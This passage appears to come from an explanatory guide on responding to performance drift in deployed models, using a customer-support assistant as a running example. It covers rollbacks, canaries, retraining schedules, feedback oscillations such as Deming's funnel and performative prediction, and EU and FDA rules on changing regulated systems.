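Here $n_{\text{new}}$ and $n_{\text{old}}$ are the numbers of such cases that each model got right. The new model passes if $z$ is at least 1. If it got 30 right and the old model got 20, $z$ is 1.4. The threshold is low, since a new model that is no better than the old one would pass about 16% of the time.

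The extra checks can make results worse. When one retraining counted the same as one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. We would expect this if most new models were improvements that the canary delayed or rejected. A canary makes more sense when a bad release would be very expensive, as with an agent that can issue refunds.

### For a trend, choose a repair and a timetable

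A rollback won't stop a decline caused by a changing world. The right repair depends on what has changed.

| Repair | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks cases well, but its predictions are too high or too low | Divide every predicted risk by 1.27 if the predicted total is 27% too high |
| Fix or refresh the data | Inputs are missing, late or out of date | Update the assistant's help articles |
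| Retrain | The right answers to the same inputs have changed | Train on conversations graded under the new refund policy |
| Replace | Retraining no longer recovers the loss, or the vendor is retiring the model | Move to a newer model and record a new baseline |

Checking the data before retraining is worthwhile because a model retrained on corrupted data will learn the faults in it. In the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, calibration worsened alongside missing and late inputs. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that corrupted data can look like real drift when a monitor tracks only errors.

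Afdideh and colleagues describe a range of options for retraining data, from the full history, which helps a model keep what it has learned, to recent data only, which lets it adapt faster.

#### How often to update

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the model's average performance over a chosen period. If performance declines steadily, the square-root rule for evaluation intervals can also set the time between updates, with different inputs. Suppose each update costs $C$ and fully restores the pass rate, which then falls by $r$ points a week, and each lost point costs $\kappa$ a week. The best interval is $\sqrt{2C/(\kappa r)}$ weeks. If refreshing the help articles costs $1,600, a lost point costs $100 a week and the pass rate falls by half a point a week, the best interval is eight weeks.

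The pass rate would then fall by four points and jump back every eight weeks. An analyst who didn't know about the refreshes could mistake this sawtooth for a natural cycle, so the refresh dates belong in the change log.

#### Scheduled or triggered updates

A team can retrain a model on fixed dates or wait for an alarm. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limited number of retrainings. The main tests used 10,000 artificial examples, with the drift starting halfway through. Performance depended on the policy when models stayed frozen between retrainings, but models that also learned a little from every new example did about equally well under all policies, including no retraining.

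The table shows the share of correct predictions after the drift began for Dasari's frozen models. For Sadeghian and colleagues, it shows correct predictions per 100 examples, minus one prediction for each retraining, on three real streams of insect-sensor data. These figures are calculated from their published totals. The canary policy's score also includes small deductions for alerts and rollbacks.

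| Policy | Dasari, abrupt | Dasari, gradual | Dasari, recurring | Sadeghian, abrupt | Sadeghian, gradual | Sadeghian, recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 51.0 | 48.7 |
| Error-rate threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 | – | – | – |
| Alarm, further checks and canary | – | – | – | 53.4 | 44.9 | 44.4 |
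| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 40.2 | 17.4 |

The schedule did best in five of the six columns. In the other, the error-rate threshold led by four points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Dasari's threshold was probably too tight to be a fair test of triggered updates. The policy was set to retrain when the error rate over the latest 200 examples exceeded 27%, against a normal rate of 23.8%. An error rate measured on 200 examples has a standard error of 3.0 points, so noise alone would often push it over the threshold. With fast retraining, the policy used its whole allowance, an average of 11.7 retrainings, before the drift, so it had none left when the drift came.

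A slower pipeline, which blocked new retrainings while one was in progress, raised the same policy's accuracy after abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, about the same as the schedule's. A triggered policy therefore needs a threshold that allows for noise and a waiting period between updates. Under gradual drift, ADWIN retrained too little, using only 30% of its allowance.

The best policy also depends on the penalty for each retraining, measured in wrong predictions, which was very low in the Sadeghian columns. On four of the 13 streams, the policy with further checks and a canary beat the schedule, the ADWIN alarm and doing nothing, but only when the penalty fell within a certain range. That range was 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions on one stream and 237 to 961 on another. Frequent retraining is worthwhile when the penalty is below the range, and doing nothing is better when it is above.

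Dasari used a linear model that received the right answers immediately. Sadeghian and colleagues mainly used decision trees and delayed the answers by 800 examples. Neither study tested a language model, so the percentages don't predict how much an assistant would gain.

### For a cycle, remove the cause, plan around it or accept it

If the discount tool fails during every sale, the team should fix the tool. If hard questions arrive every weekend, the company can put more staff on weekend shifts or switch to a prompt written for those questions. If the swing in performance is harmless and its low point stays above the minimum acceptable level, the team can leave the system alone.

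Retraining to follow a cycle works only if it is fast. Suppose conditions follow a sinusoid with amplitude $A$ and period $P$, and each update fits the model to the conditions of $L$ weeks ago. The mismatch between the model and current conditions then has amplitude

$$2A\left|\sin\frac{\pi L}{P}\right|$$

A model that stays tuned to average conditions has a mismatch of amplitude $A$. For delays of up to half a cycle, updating reduces this amplitude only if the delay $L$ is less than $P/6$, where $P$ is the length of the cycle. For an eight-week cycle, the limit is about 1.3 weeks, and updating with a four-week delay doubles the mismatch to $2A$.

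Sadeghian and colleagues tested their system on weather data in which they reversed the pattern every 2,253 examples. A full update took about 6,390 examples, so the pattern reversed again before the update finished, and the system did worse than no response in 25 of 30 runs. When the dates of the changes are known, a team can switch between saved configurations on those dates without waiting for new data.

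### How corrections create oscillations

#### Deming's funnel

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel and a marble to show how adjusting a stable process, which he called tampering, can make it worse. As the Deming Institute explains, the player drops a marble through the funnel towards a target on a sheet of paper, and may move the funnel after each drop. If the funnel is already over the target and the marble lands three centimetres to the right, the miss is random, and moving the funnel three centimetres to the left to compensate puts it off target.

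Suppose the support team can raise or lower the assistant's pass rate by changing how readily it hands cases to human staff. Let $u_t$ be the setting's distance from the target in week $t$ and $e_t$ be independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The reading misses the target by $z_t = u_t + e_t$. If the team corrects a fraction $g$ of each miss, the next setting is

$$u_{t+1} = u_t - g z_t = (1-g)u_t - g e_t$$

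The current setting and the new noise are independent, so their variances add. Once the variance of the setting has levelled off at $V$,

$$V = (1-g)^2 V + g^2\sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{g}{2-g}\,\sigma^2$$

The variance of the readings is $V$ plus the noise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_t) = \frac{g}{2-g}\,\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = \frac{2}{2-g}\,\sigma^2$$

If the team corrects every miss in full, $g$ is 1 and the variance doubles. The typical spread of the assistant's readings grows from 2.1 points to 3.0. Its true pass rate, which would have stayed constant without the corrections, is typically 2.1 points from the target. Successive readings also have a correlation of −0.5, so a high week tends to follow a low one. Correcting a fifth of each miss increases the variance by only 11%.

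Deming's other rules are worse. If the player measures each correction from the target instead of from the funnel's current position, the marble lands on alternating sides of the target, further away each time. Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, says the system "explodes". If the player always aims at the spot where the last marble landed, the process becomes a random walk. Training each language model on text from the previous one carries a similar risk. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that repeated training on generated text can make models degenerate.

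The doubling applies only to a stable process. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that stable processes are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control has worked well for decades. If the assistant's true level wandered at random by one point a week, it would typically be about seven points from the target after a year without correction. Correcting 37% of each measured miss would typically keep it 1.6 points from the target, and correcting every miss in full would keep it 2.3 points away.

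#### Corrections that arrive late

A reporting delay can produce a cycle even without noise. Suppose a fault cuts the pass rate from 90% to 85%, and each weekly report takes a week to prepare. Each week the team corrects the full gap in the latest report, without allowing for the previous week's correction, which the report doesn't yet reflect. The pass rate in weeks 1 to 8 is then 85%, 85%, 90%, 95%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and the six-week cycle repeats indefinitely. If the team corrects only a quarter of the gap each time, the rate returns to 90% without overshooting.

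#### Predictions that change what they predict

A deployed model can also change the data that the team uses to retrain it. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this feedback. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appears when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Each retraining finds the model with the lowest average loss $\ell$ on the data that the last one produced:

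$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. According to their theorem, as restated in a later survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), retraining settles on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data responds to a change in the model, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change.

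Suppose the support page shows a forecast wait, and customers who see a long forecast come back later. The actual wait is 20 minutes minus half the forecast. If the first forecast is 20 minutes, the actual wait is 10. The retrained model forecasts 10, and the wait becomes 15. The next forecasts are 15, 12.5 and 13.75 minutes, and they settle at 13.3. Here, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\gamma/\beta$ is 1. If each extra minute in the forecast cut the wait by a full minute, the forecasts would alternate between 20 and 0 forever.

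Decisions with a cut-off can violate the condition because a tiny change in a prediction can flip the decision. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case in which retraining alternates endlessly between 0 and 1. Something similar could happen if the company sent refund questions to human staff whenever a model predicted a failure rate above 20%. Staff would resolve nearly all of them, so the retrained model would predict few failures and the questions would go back to the assistant. The assistant would fail on 30% of them, and the next model would send them to staff again. Always leaving a small random share of the questions with the assistant would show how it performs and stop the loop.

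Even when repeated retraining settles on a stable model, that model may not be the best available. It has the lowest loss on the data that results from its own deployment, but a different model might have a lower loss on the data that would result from deploying that one instead.

### A ladder of responses

When the cause is unclear, a team can start with a cheap repair and move to stronger ones if it fails. Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G*, propose such a ladder for small models that control mobile networks. An alarm goes off when a model's inputs or outputs stay far from their reference distribution. The system then takes up to four steps:

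1. It recalibrates the statistics that put the inputs on a standard scale.
2. It fine-tunes a small set of added parameters on recent data.
3. If a limited number of attempts fail, it switches to the most suitable alternative model.
4. If there is no suitable alternative, it falls back on fixed safety rules.

Ghassemi and colleagues used an emulation to test the sequence of repairs, from recalibration to a replacement model. They injected the drift themselves, recorded only that the detector had responded, and emulated the alternative models. They left the choice of statistical test, threshold and monitoring window to a future deployment study. The emulation shows that the software can move from recalibration to a replacement model. It does not show that the software would detect real drift or choose the right repair.

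Working up a ladder of repairs also takes time. If the support team needs two weekly readings to judge each repair, three failed repairs take six weeks. After a harmful release, the team should therefore start with rollback, which isn't a step on this ladder.

After a rollback, a pause keeps the system from immediately retraining on the same bad data. Sadeghian and colleagues block retraining after a corruption fault until the data has been clean for 200 consecutive examples or a time limit expires. If the new model was merely worse, the pause is shorter, and a severe loss of accuracy can end it early.

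### When severity matters more than shape

Suppose one of the 200 conversations that graders read this week contains dangerous advice about a faulty battery. The true rate could plausibly be between about 0.01% and 2.8%. At 10,000 conversations a week, that means between one and 280 dangerous replies. The team can't tell whether the problem is new, growing or recurrent, but even the lowest figure justifies acting the same day.

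The team may be able to stop only the dangerous part, for instance by sending all battery questions to human staff. It should stop the whole assistant if it can't isolate the problem, or if an agent is taking harmful actions that nobody can reverse. Stopping also has risks. If a hospital switches off a system that predicts when patients will deteriorate, staff need to take over its checks, so the fallback must be ready in advance.

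### Rules for changing regulated systems

In regulated fields, a repair can require approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical software submit a predetermined change control plan. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, the maker specifies in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will keep the device safe and effective, then monitors real-world performance. A planned retraining can fit well within such a plan, but an improvised repair may fall outside it. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found submissions often lack the technical details needed to judge a model's reliability and changes.

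The EU AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, whose purpose makes them important to safety or people's rights. Before launch, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification", and requires a new assessment, in either of two cases:

- It alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.
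- The original assessment did not plan for it, and it affects compliance with the requirements.

If a system continues to learn after launch, changes that the provider defined and documented in the original assessment don't count. The provider must also run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing evidence about performance and risks in actual use.

Under this definition, drift in an unchanged system isn't a modification, but retraining to correct it could be. Restoring a version that has passed an assessment should usually raise fewer questions than releasing a new one.

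These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

European Commission guidelines use a threshold of one-third of the original training computation to judge modifications to general-purpose models. Afdideh and colleagues relay the objection that editing a model's stored knowledge can change its behaviour substantially with almost no computation.

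### The support assistant in week 10

Suppose the assistant's pass rate is 85% in week 10. The team serves the version from before week 7 alongside the current one and grades 680 conversations from each. At $2 a conversation, this costs about $2,700.

If a release caused the step change, the old version should pass about 90% of its conversations and the new one 85%. In that case, the team restores the old version for everyone and looks for the fault. If the cause is the rule about handing more cases to staff, and the company wants to keep that rule, the team leaves the assistant alone and resets the baseline.

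If the help articles are going stale, both versions pass about 85% because they use the same old articles. The earlier readings should also show a slow decline, with a pass rate near 87% in week 6. The team then updates the articles, plans another refresh in eight weeks and keeps the launch baseline.

If the pass rate follows an eight-week cycle in customers' questions, both versions again pass about 85%, but the rate was near 95% in week 6. The team leaves the prompt alone, looks for the cause and schedules extra staff for the next low point, in week 18. If the pass rate isn't back near 90% in week 12, the team should reconsider the diagnosis.
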